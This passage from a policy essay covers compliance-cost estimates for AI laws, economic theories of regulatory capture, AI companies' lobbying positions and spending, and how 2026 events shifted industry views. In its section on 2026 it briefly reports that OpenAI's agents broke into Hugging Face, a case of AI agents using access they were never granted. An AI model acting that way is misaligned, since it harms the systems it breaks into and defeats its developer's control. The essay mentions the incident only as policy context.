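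All these figures apply to the 2021 draft, which had no separate rules for general-purpose models. They can't be used to estimate the cost of the EU's later code of practice for such models, SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. An estimate for those rules would have to count developers instead of €170,000 systems, and an independent analyst would need to know what each developer spent on safety documents before the law. The cost of the yearly audits in Illinois should be easier to estimate, because auditors will charge fees.

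### The $600 billion estimate

In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), divided the estimated savings into $39 billion from cheaper federal contracts and $561 billion from extra tax revenue, both over the period to 2035. When CFO Dive reported the estimate, it pointed out that CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google.

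For the contracts, Wagener assumed that the government would spend $1.3 trillion over ten years on consultants, accountants and similar firms. CCIA's own research centre had found that workers who use AI are 15% more productive. He assumed that preemption would raise AI adoption in these firms by 20%, multiplied the two percentages to get a 3% gain, and applied it to the $1.3 trillion. He gives no evidence for the 20%. The multiplication works only if 20% means an extra 20 workers in every 100. If 40 in 100 already used AI, a 20% increase would add eight more workers, and the saving would be about $16 billion.

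The tax revenue makes up 94% of the total. Wagener started from a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035. He phased the gain in, from $47 billion in 2026 to $659 billion in 2035, and assumed the government would collect 17.3% of it in tax.

Wagener's link between this gain and preemption is weak. Penn Wharton forecast the effect of AI, but in his table Wagener attributes the whole gain to preemption by comparing GDP with preemption to the official baseline. This in effect assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years if state laws stayed in place. In his text, he claims only that adoption "would likely slow significantly".

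The two halves of the estimate are also inconsistent. If preemption raised adoption by 20% across the whole economy, as Wagener assumed for contractors, and the gains from AI rose in proportion, preemption would account for one sixth of the gain. The extra tax revenue would then be about $94 billion instead of $561 billion, and even that figure would depend on the unsupported 20%.

Wagener calls his estimate conservative because he used the lowest of four forecasts of AI's economic impact. That is a cautious assumption about how much AI will add to GDP, but not about how much of that gain depends on preemption, which the estimate is supposed to measure.

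Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), he had put the savings at up to $269 billion. He assumed a larger productivity gain then, 25%, for workers who use AI, but added the same $120 billion to GDP every year instead of letting the gain grow. The total more than doubled between May and November because he changed his assumption about how AI's benefits build up over time, and he had no new measurement of how state laws affect adoption.

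State laws could still slow the spread of AI, especially if they conflict. Researchers could estimate how much by comparing adoption in states with strict and lenient laws, but neither CCIA estimate does this. Jordan Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cites a Common Sense Institute projection that Colorado will lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output because of its AI law. These, too, are forecasts of wider economic losses rather than compliance spending.

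### How forecasts compare with later costs

AI laws are too new to provide many tests of cost forecasts, but older rules offer some evidence. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared government agencies' forecasts with later assessments of 28 rules, mostly on pollution and safety at work. The agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for 3.

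Unit costs, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were different: for rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), overestimates were about as common as underestimates. The estimated total was often too high because a rule achieved less than the agency had expected. If a rule removes half as much pollution as planned, at the planned cost per ton, its total cost and its benefits are both half of what the agency expected.

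An earlier version of the study, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), covers 25 rules and gives more detail. It counts a forecast as accurate if the later figure was within 25% of it, or within the forecast's own margin of error.

| What the agency forecast | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Impossible to determine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
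| Unit cost | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

State and foreign agencies made six of the twelve overestimates of unit cost. Agencies also overestimated costs for seven of the eight rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, which let a company profit from finding a cheaper way to cut pollution. The best-known case is sulphur dioxide, where permits were far cheaper than industry had predicted.

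One reason for the overestimates was new technology. In 1986, when the EPA analysed the phase-out of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, nobody had a commercial process for making one of the substitutes. From 1991, most new American car air conditioners contained it. Sometimes the solution was much simpler. Before regulators limited the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle, one estimate was that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. The farmers adapted and had to destroy only three cows.

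The first estimates in these cases may still have been right when analysts made them. Companies often had years to prepare while the government was still negotiating a rule. Harrington and colleagues point out that if a rule had come into force immediately, it might have cost nearly as much as first estimated. For AI developers, the time between a law's passage and its first deadline may therefore affect the cost as much as the law's duties do.

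Weak compliance also kept costs below estimates. Steel companies spent much less than expected on OSHA's 1976 rule for coke ovens, mainly because many of them didn't fully comply. Employers met OSHA's lead rule largely by giving workers protective gear instead of cleaning the air, and lead levels in the plants were still extremely high years later. An AI developer could similarly save money by publishing a vague safety framework, and the law would then look cheap partly because it had achieved little.

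Agencies also tended to soften rules late in the process without updating the cost estimate. In one group of twelve rules that Harrington and colleagues cite, the agency made cost-saving changes to every rule before finalizing it. Agencies sometimes estimated the highest plausible cost instead of the most likely one, because a court might later ask them to prove that companies could afford to comply.

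Strategic exaggeration is harder to prove. Agencies get much of their data from the companies they regulate, and *Do Regulatory Agencies Overestimate the Compliance Costs of Their Regulations*, a comment sent to the US budget office, lists the companies' incentive to inflate their costs as one cause of error. A 1980 study by the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett found that EPA forecasts of capital spending on pollution control ranged from 26% below the actual figure to 156% above it, and that industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. That gap is consistent with exaggeration, but companies may also not know about cheaper methods until they have to look for them.

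Most later research also finds that overestimates are more common than underestimates. The EPA has reappraised some of its own forecasts too. In its review of a mercury rule, discussed in Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022), the agency concluded that rules should let companies choose how to comply. That freedom tends to lower costs and helps if conditions change unexpectedly. SB 53 has some of this flexibility because developers write their own safety protocols.

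Halving the forecast cost of an AI law would still be a mistake. Harrington and colleagues could only use rules that someone had already studied, and economists had taken a particular interest in those with economic incentives. Forecasts for AI laws could also be too low. As computing power gets cheaper, more developers may cross a threshold of 10^26 operations than legislators expected. The total cost could then exceed the forecast even if each developer spent less than predicted.

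### What the figures leave out

The finding that agencies overestimate costs applies to direct costs, such as equipment, staff and maintenance. Harrington and colleagues list other costs that agencies don't normally count, including managers' time, discouraged investment and delayed innovation. Two 1990 economic modelling studies they cite suggested that the long-run cost of regulation to society was 30–50% higher than companies' direct spending.

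The same problem remains after a rule takes effect. Researchers can ask companies what they spent on compliance, but they can't directly observe start-ups that were never founded or products that were never built. Economists have tried to measure such losses for the EU's data protection law by comparing investment and products before and after it took effect.

Analysts of AI laws have treated these losses very differently. The Center for Data Innovation left deterred investment and departing entrepreneurs out of its €31 billion estimate because it couldn't quantify them, according to ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021). Slower adoption of AI makes up almost all of CCIA's estimate. The European Commission's impact assessment acknowledged that developers might move investment towards uses the Act didn't cover, but its summary table left the indirect costs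 of meeting the requirements blank.

The assessment also gives an example of why a lost product isn't always a loss to society. Recruitment software might be profitable only if its provider doesn't have to prevent it from discriminating against women. If the law kept that software off the market, an economist would record lower sales, but preventing such discrimination is one of the law's purposes.

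Critics' figures often leave out benefits. Neither Mueller's total nor Wagener's subtracts anything for the harm that the rules might prevent. Supporters also use speculative figures. The Commission's assessment cites research for the European Parliament which suggested that a common EU framework for AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030, compared with separate national rules. Like the CCIA estimate, this figure compares two possible futures, only one of which can be observed.

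Agencies have a mixed record on benefits as well. *Presume Much*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, summarises retrospective reviews by the research group Resources for the Future. Across 22 environmental rules or requirements, regulators had overestimated the benefits by at least 25% in ten cases, been fairly accurate in six, and underestimated them in six. For one vehicle inspection programme, the EPA slightly underestimated the cost of repairs and greatly overestimated how much they would reduce emissions.

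Forecasting benefits is even harder for rules on frontier models, because the main benefit would be a lower chance of a disaster that has never happened. Analysts can instead calculate how large the benefit would need to be to justify the cost. Suppose a law costs $50 million a year (this number and those that follow are again invented). If the disaster would cause $1 billion in damage, the law's benefits match its cost only if it lowers the yearly chance of that disaster by five percentage points. If the disaster would cause $100 billion in damage, a reduction of 0.05 percentage points is enough.

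## Who gains from tight rules and who gains from light ones

A law can meet that break-even test and still have few people pushing for it, because a handful of companies bear its costs while millions of people share its benefits. Four well-known economic theories try to explain whose wishes end up in regulation. None was developed with AI in mind, but each implies something about which rules frontier developers will fight and which they will welcome.

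### Four theories of who gets the rules they want

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people in a large group often don't help pay to promote an interest they share, because each member enjoys the result whether or not they contributed. Small groups do better, according to Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008), partly because they can give members a private reason to do their share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety rule costs five developers $10 million a year each and is worth $1 a year to each of 200 million people. The country would be $150 million a year better off with the rule, but each developer has good reason to hire lobbyists to oppose it, and hardly any of the people who benefit would write a letter supporting it.

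Olson's theory predicts that developers will organise against costly rules more easily than the public will organise for them. It also predicts that start-ups will organise badly, because they are numerous and small, unless someone with a stake in many of them, such as a venture capital firm, lobbies for them. The theory is less helpful for explaining why some developers ask for rules.

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Governments can compel people and companies can't. An industry might want to use that power to get four things: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, action on rival or complementary products, and fixed prices. Barriers can be worth more than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. One of Stigler's examples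 of such a barrier was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

For frontier AI, this predicts that established developers will favour licences or safety standards that newcomers struggle to meet. It also predicts that sellers of closed models will want limits on downloadable, open-weight models, much as butter producers wanted to suppress margarine, and that AI companies will want public help with power supply and data centres, as airlines supported subsidies for airports.

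Stigler also described limits on what an industry can get. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so they tend to receive favourable terms. When the US government gave oil refineries import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest 3.8%. SB 53's revenue threshold fits this pattern because it gives smaller developers better terms.

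Sam Peltzman, in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), turned Stigler's argument into a formal model. The more a politician gives to one group, the more opposition she provokes and the harder it is to quiet. A politician who wants to stay in office therefore stops before the favoured group has everything it wants. The model predicts compromises that shift when voters start paying attention. Suppose that dropping an audit requirement would win a legislator campaign help worth 5,000 votes and lose her the votes of 2,000 people who worry about AI. She would drop it. If an accident raised the number of lost votes to 8,000, she would keep it, even though the developers' interests hadn't changed.

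Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) draws on his work reviewing proposed regulations for a US government council. He joined in 1976 expecting to teach regulators some economics, but found that industry representatives were sometimes afraid he would succeed in removing costly rules. He compared them to bootleggers, who support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they profit when their competition is shut. Baptists support the same laws on moral grounds, which gives the public a good reason for them.

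For AI, the Baptists might be researchers who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers might be developers that can afford compliance better than their rivals. Light rules can attract the same kind of coalition. Some people may support them out of a sincere belief that open models protect freedom or national security, and an investor may support them because they raise the value of a portfolio. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a later paper by an economist who served in several administrations, also applies Yandle's idea to deregulation and finds that the winning moral arguments can change dramatically when the administration changes.

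### When a large developer profits from a rule

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, share the worry that fixed compliance costs can entrench large firms. For example, a hypothetical rule might cost each developer it covers $10 million a year, regardless of size.

| Annual revenue | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost with a $500 million revenue threshold |
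|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $10 million (0.05% of revenue) | $10 million (0.05%) |
| $600 million | $10 million (1.7%) | $10 million (1.7%) |
| $50 million | $10 million (20%) | Nothing |

Relative to revenue, the rule costs the smallest developer 400 times as much as it costs the largest. But the $20 billion developer still loses $10 million, so it gains only if the rule weakens its competitors enough to bring it more than $10 million in extra profit.

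Suppose the $50 million developer can't afford the rule and closes, and the largest developer keeps 50 cents of every extra dollar of sales as profit. The largest developer would need $20 million of new sales to break even, or 40% of the closed company's sales. If ten such companies closed, it would need only 4% of their combined sales, and it would still break even if the rest went to other rivals or to free models.

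The break-even point is even lower for a developer that already does most of what the rule requires. If the rule adds only $2 million to its costs, it needs just $4 million in new sales, or 8% of one closed rival's business. Anthropic said it already followed the practices in SB 53. If it did, and complying was expensive for a competitor, Anthropic could gain more easily than most developers.

A $500 million threshold largely removes that possibility. The small developer pays nothing and stays in business, so the largest one bears the cost without gaining its customers. The largest developer could still benefit at the expense of the $600 million developer, but a cost of 1.7% of revenue is much less likely to put a company out of business. The threshold also creates a new problem for growing companies, because with the same 50% margin, a developer that crosses it needs about $20 million more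 in sales to be as well off as it was just below it.

Compliance costs aren't entirely fixed, because a company that releases more models has more to test and document. This narrows the gap in relative burden between large and small developers. A start-up that builds products on another company's model may have no compliance costs of its own, though the developer could raise its prices or persuade lawmakers to put the duties on its customers. According to Vipra and Korinek, Google, Microsoft and others pressed the EU to regulate these downstream companies instead of the providers of general-purpose models.

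### What companies asked for

In February 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and in April it published 10,068 of them. For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 closely and used a language model to classify the full set. The table summarises positions from their analysis. The last column is an inference from each group's business, because few companies describe their commercial advantage in their comments.

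| Who | Position in early 2025 | Likely commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal preemption of state laws; a place for both open and closed models | Fast releases and one set of rules for its products |
| Anthropic | Required tests if evidence shows critical national security risks; stronger export controls on computing power and some model weights | Rules that hold rivals to practices it says it already follows |
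| Google | Preemption of state laws on frontier models; rules matched to the risk of each use; no forced disclosure of trade secrets | Can spread fixed costs over many products |
| Meta | Preemption; no export controls on open model weights | Wide use of the models it released openly |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Punish harmful uses; avoid compliance duties based on how developers build models | The value of its start-up investments |
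| Smaller technology companies | Divided: Workday and ServiceNow backed voluntary standards, while Cloudflare wanted free global transfer of open models | Low fixed costs and access to other companies' models |

OpenAI and Anthropic have similar businesses but took very different positions, and only Anthropic called for required tests. Commercial interest therefore can't fully explain what a developer asks for. Anthropic may have stronger beliefs about the danger, may profit more from a reputation for safety, or both.

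Andreessen Horowitz argued that complicated compliance duties would deter innovation by "Little Tech" without making it easier to punish criminals. This position is slightly puzzling, because a compute or revenue threshold would exempt most start-ups. But the firm also has a financial reason to care about rules for large developers, since a venture investor hopes a few of its start-ups will become large.

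Open-weight developers, which can't switch off downloaded copies of their models, defended openness. IBM argued that openness improves safety by letting more people find and fix flaws. Anthropic wanted export restrictions on certain model weights, and Amazon also saw openness as a security risk. Stigler's theory predicts that sellers of closed models will seek limits on open ones, but OpenAI called open versus closed a false choice.

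The chip maker Nvidia, which isn't among the sixteen large technology companies in the study, has different interests from the developers because it can sell to all of them. A duty to publish a safety framework would barely affect it, but it could lose customers under the export controls on computing power that Anthropic requested. Amazon and Microsoft also asked for investment in energy and computing infrastructure, which fits Stigler's airport example.

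### Whether business speaks with one voice

*AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) compares the views of businesses and other groups in 505 submissions to a consultation that the European Commission held in 2020, before it proposed the AI Act. Respondents rated the importance of six possible mandatory requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping, on a scale from 1 to 5. The predicted average was 4.18 for businesses, 4.54 for academic institutions, 4.72 for NGOs and 4.76 for other groups, which included trade unions and public authorities.

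Businesses wanted looser rules than everyone else but still considered mandatory requirements important. Technology companies scored 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This counts against the idea that companies that buy AI want much stricter rules than companies that make it.

But high ratings were easy to give in 2020, because nobody yet knew exactly what the requirements would involve. In June 2023, after the European Parliament had adopted its position on the Act, about 150 executives signed an open letter calling for laxer rules. The consultation also predates ChatGPT. Because so many scores were near the maximum, real differences between groups may not have shown up. Tallberg and colleagues are cautious about applying the results to organisations that didn't take part.

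Carvão and colleagues concluded that the American industry "does not speak with one voice". Their finding is compatible with the European result because they looked at specific proposals rather than an average rating. The companies mostly agreed on American leadership, light regulation and a single federal rulebook, but disagreed about required tests, export controls and open models. IBM and Microsoft also put more weight on public trust than OpenAI or Meta did.

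The close reading of 45 submissions is better evidence for this than the automated classification. The researchers counted trade associations and non-technology companies as "civil society", so their totals don't separate business from everyone else. In a trial, two language models agreed on about 85% of the political labels. Companies were writing to an administration that had just ordered barriers to AI removed, which probably encouraged them to stress competitiveness. The lead author is a former IBM executive who now invests in start-ups, and the working paper had not been through formal review.

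When a trade association calls a rule too strict, it may accurately reflect its average member's view of regulation but misrepresent several members' views of a particular clause.

### What changed in 2026

By June 2026, some executives who had wanted the government to leave AI alone were asking for a formal federal framework. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes three government actions that preceded this change. On June 2, Trump signed an order that asked companies to submit models voluntarily for a 30-day review before release. Ten days later, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, after Amazon's chief executive raised security concerns. It then pressed OpenAI to limit the launch of its Sol model to about 20 approved partners.

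Executives told Politico that this improvised approach was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, which represents leading AI companies, said there was "a real need for a formal process". Companies were afraid to complain too loudly in case the government retaliated. By June 27, the administration had allowed Anthropic to share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies but was still blocking Fable 5 without explanation.

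In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On September 9, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) says it is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

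Companies might have changed their positions because they had come to see AI as more dangerous, wanted predictable rules, or expected regulation to give them a commercial advantage. The timing suggests that in June they wanted predictability. The executives spoke before the Hugging Face attack, so they weren't reacting to it, and they had just watched the government restrict three models without a published standard. Politico's sources were mostly anonymous, though, so it is unclear which companies held this view.

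Asking for a formal process is also different from asking for strict rules. One executive described the situation in June as "a de facto European-style licensing regime", and an OpenAI executive expected the voluntary review to replace it. A formal framework could easily have been less strict than what companies faced that month.

OpenAI's call in September is harder to explain. The attack may well have changed the company's view of the risks, since its own models had done something it had failed to prevent. But the attack also made regulation more likely, and a company that expects a law has good reason to help shape it. A single national law would also suit OpenAI commercially, especially if it replaced state laws, as the company had requested in 2025. Vipra and Korinek note that OpenAI's chief executive was already asking for more regulation in 2023. The company's emphasis has therefore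 moved back and forth, so it is less certain that its beliefs have changed for good.

The accord is weak evidence that the companies' beliefs changed, because signing it exposed them to no legal penalty. Stronger evidence would be a company's support for a rule that costs it more than its rivals, or for a federal law that leaves stricter state laws in force. The accord also doesn't fit Stigler's theory particularly well, since a voluntary agreement doesn't stop new competitors from entering the market. It fits Peltzman's theory better, because it let the president show voters that he had acted while costing the firms little.

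### Capture charges against both sides

Some critics accuse AI companies of regulatory capture when they ask for rules, as Sacks did with Anthropic. Others make the same accusation when companies oppose rules, as Birhane and colleagues do in their study of the industry's influence. Both accusations can be true, but neither quite fits the European lobbying that Vipra and Korinek describe, in which large developers accepted regulation as long as other companies had to comply with it.

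But if support and opposition both count as signs of capture, no position a company takes could clear it. Stigler's theory has a similar weakness. He admitted that some rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, plainly hurt the regulated industry, but maintained that his theory explained those too. An essay in ProMarket argues that his famous line about industry acquiring regulation is overstated. His own statistics on occupational licensing were mixed, with over half of the estimated effects not statistically significant. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article.

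It would be fairer to judge a rule by its effects than by who supports it. Even when a company has influenced a rule and gained from it, critics still need to show that the public lost. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises Peltzman's later view that rules can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. His examples are the approval of new medicines, which established companies can afford more easily, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, which led many smaller banks to exit.

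The same trade-off could arise in AI. Vipra and Korinek warn that OpenAI's safety proposals could protect its market position "no matter what the intentions are". They also acknowledge that fierce competition may lead developers to cut corners on safety, and that a few companies are easier to monitor than many. They recommend high safety standards and measures to keep the market open to new firms. The Brookings Institution, which published their work, discloses funding from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon but says donors don't influence its findings. To apply the test consistently, we have to judge their argument on its merits too.

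### Why a state may prefer light rules

Governments also have their own interests, because they compete for developers. Suppose a developer brings its home state $100 million a year in wages and taxes, and its models cause $300 million a year in expected harm nationwide, $30 million of it in that state. A strict rule would prevent all of the harm if the developer stayed. But if it moved to a state without the rule and carried on as before, its former home would lose the $100 million and still suffer the $30 million in harm.

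Each state therefore has a reason to keep its rules light, even if all of them would be better off with the same strict rule. This is Olson's problem again, with states in place of citizens. A state bears the whole loss when a developer leaves but receives only a small part of the safety benefit of a strict rule.

A developer's threat to leave a state is weaker when the law covers everyone who serves customers there, especially if the market is large. Developers may also be reluctant to leave a place where many of their engineers live. This may help explain why California, home to several leading AI companies, was willing to pass SB 53. A small state has less bargaining power, even if its residents want the same protection.

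Tallberg and colleagues found that businesses and other groups disagreed more in countries with more developed commercial AI sectors. The predicted business rating for mandatory requirements fell from about 4.4 where the sector was weakest to 4.1 where it was strongest. Governments with the most developers to lose may therefore also face the sharpest conflict over how strict to be.

A federal minimum would stop American states from undercutting one another, and floor preemption would still let them set stricter rules. Countries would still compete with one another. Vipra and Korinek observe that large technology companies have used rivalry with China as another argument in their lobbying, and that smaller ones have used it to seek government favours.

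## How lobbying works on a law before and after it passes

While legislators are drafting a bill, companies can ask them to change its wording or drop it. After the vote, companies can ask for a veto, press regulators over the details, seek a delay or go to court. The EU and Colorado both passed AI laws in 2024, and both changed them before the duties for high-risk AI systems took effect.

### From private meetings to threats to leave

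Private meetings are the most direct channel. One expert quoted in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said that politicians "kind of have to meet with" lobbyists because refusing would look like a snub. Another said that 77% of the registered meetings senior members of the European Commission held about AI in 2023 were with industry.

Lobbyists can also propose wording for a bill. In *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, accuses Meta of trying to insert a clause into the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry immunity from child-safety and privacy claims. A clause like that could matter more to a company than the rest of the bill, and outsiders often can't tell who wrote it.

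Trade associations let companies lobby together. Politicians may take an association's position for an industry consensus, but Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought the biggest members often have the most say in that position. After New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, two trade associations asked the governor to veto it, according to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules. One was CCIA, the source of the $600 billion estimate, and the other was Tech:NYC, which Meta co-founded.

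Some coalitions have small firms speak for them because legislators tend to sympathise with small firms. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple provided more than half the funding of ACT, an association that says it represents small app developers. Small firms in a coalition like this may sincerely agree with its main funder, but it is worth checking whether the rule they oppose would apply to them.

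Consultation comments and open letters are public, so opponents can answer them. An agency has to consider the comments it receives on a proposed rule, whereas an open letter gets its influence mainly from press coverage and the prominence of its signatories. Birhane and colleagues describe one letter, signed by hundreds of chief executives, that presented innovation and regulation as alternatives.

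Research can also spread a company's views. Casper and colleagues found that a prominent proposal for "evidence-based" AI policy didn't disclose the industry affiliations of five of its seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta. Readers would have wanted to know about these ties, even though they don't make the proposal wrong. Companies can also fund or promote academics who already agree with them, as one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees pointed out, so they don't necessarily have to change a researcher's mind.

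Finally, a company can threaten to withdraw its products. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. The threat was easy to make, but carrying it out would have meant giving up one of OpenAI's largest markets.

### What companies spend, and on what

US law requires companies to report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. Most of the 2025 figures in the table come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories During First Year*. Anthropic's 2025 figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The 2026 figures come from Issue One's later analysis.

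| Company | 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.62 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | About $3 million |
| Nvidia | $4.95 million | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | $1.2 million |

*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Amazon spent $17.89 million on lobbying in 2025. It puts Alphabet's spending at $13.1 million, about $3.5 million less than Issue One's figure. The figures may differ because Alphabet files through several subsidiaries, as Fortune (2026) notes.

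The AI developers' lobbying spending is growing much faster than Meta's. Anthropic's first-quarter spending more than quadrupled in a year, while Meta's fell by about $900,000 to $7.1 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These were records for all three companies. Meta spent $5.9 million, slightly more than the three combined, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

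The $7.5 million in Infobae's headline comes from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, but the companies' own figures add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to differences in accounting. Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying, which also covers state lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the definition in the federal lobbying law, so small differences between Nvidia's figure and theirs mean little.

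None of these totals measures lobbying about AI rules alone, because companies list the subjects they discussed but don't have to say how much they spent on each. Meta's filings for late 2025 covered children's online safety and chip exports as well as AI regulation, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported that the big technology companies have also long lobbied on tax, competition, privacy, content moderation and encryption.

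Even companies that only build AI lobby on many issues besides AI regulation. Anthropic's third-quarter lobbying filing included the electricity costs of data centres, and OpenAI's included antitrust protection for competitors that share safety information. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) reports that OpenAI also lobbied on copyright and Nvidia on quantum computing. Some of the spending is meant to win government support. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the Financial Times that the companies were lobbying as much for a helpful industrial policy as against regulation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

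The totals also don't show which side a company is on. Anthropic outspends OpenAI, and it supported SB 53 and lobbied against a federal override of state AI laws in 2025. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore exaggerated when he said, in a quote published by Infobae, that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation. Bloomberg Government calculated that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, but their clients include groups that AI could hurt, such as the music industry.

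Lobbying totals leave out other kinds of influence. In 2026, the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia joined a White House advisory council on AI, along with Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz. A seat probably gives them better access than a team of lobbyists could, and it adds nothing to their companies' lobbying spending. Super PACs report their campaign spending in separate filings.

### Which channels experts consider important

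Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. They showed the interviewees a list of ways to influence policy and asked which ones mattered most for AI.

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
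| Advocacy | Meetings, events and other direct lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing policy through researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing policy through the press | 7 |
| Information overload | Giving officials more material than they can assess | 1 |
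| Procedural obstruction | Delaying or disrupting official processes | 1 |

Agenda-setting can make ordinary lobbying unnecessary, because a company may never have to ask for an amendment if legislators already see the problem the way it does. Some interviewees thought that voluntary safety policies, such as the one Anthropic published in 2023, were setting the agenda for regulation. The frameworks in SB 53 closely resemble these policies, so companies had designed the format before legislators made it compulsory. Starting from existing practice can be sensible, and Wei and colleagues say that this kind of agenda-setting isn't always harmful.

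The interviewees worried more about weak rules than about rules that shut out competitors. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Most didn't believe companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were concerned about how much influence the industry had.

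The table shows how many experts considered a channel important, not how much it changes laws. The team didn't contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so it lacked the perspective of the people doing the lobbying. The interviews also took place before most of the laws in this dispute existed. Several experts expected the "revolving door", in which people move between government and industry jobs, to become more important once there were rules to interpret.

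### What companies write in public comments

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 40 federal dockets on AI in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. A docket is the file in which an agency collects comments on a proposed rule or a request for information. From 13,698 comments, they removed mass-campaign duplicates, comments shorter than two pages and some others, then used a language model to find the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

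For comments of typical length, businesses cited an estimated four or so sources, trade associations about seven, and universities and civil society groups more than nine. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. Businesses relied mostly on websites, while universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

AI companies' public comments contain unusually few technical sources, which weakens one common account of how firms win. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described "information capture", in which well-resourced participants gain control over a rule by submitting more technical material than anyone else can check. Wei and colleagues' interviews also give little support to this account, since only one interviewee mentioned information overload.

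The result compares comments of equal length, so it doesn't rule out a large number of very long ones. The researchers also removed supplementary reports attached to comments, where a company might put most of its technical material, although only 165 submissions had more than one attachment. A developer could also give the agency new evidence without citing anything, for example by describing unpublished test results from its own laboratory.

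Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, and government documents more than twice as often. Many of these associations represent businesses, so companies may be leaving the legal argument to them. Treating the two as separate groups could therefore understate industry's contribution.

The study doesn't cover private access, because a docket contains only what people submitted to it. A company that can explain its objections to a senior official in person has less need to write a well-referenced comment. In nine of Wei and colleagues' interviews, interviewees also raised withholding information, the opposite of flooding. A company that withheld its test results would probably submit the kind of sparsely sourced comment that Tran and colleagues found.

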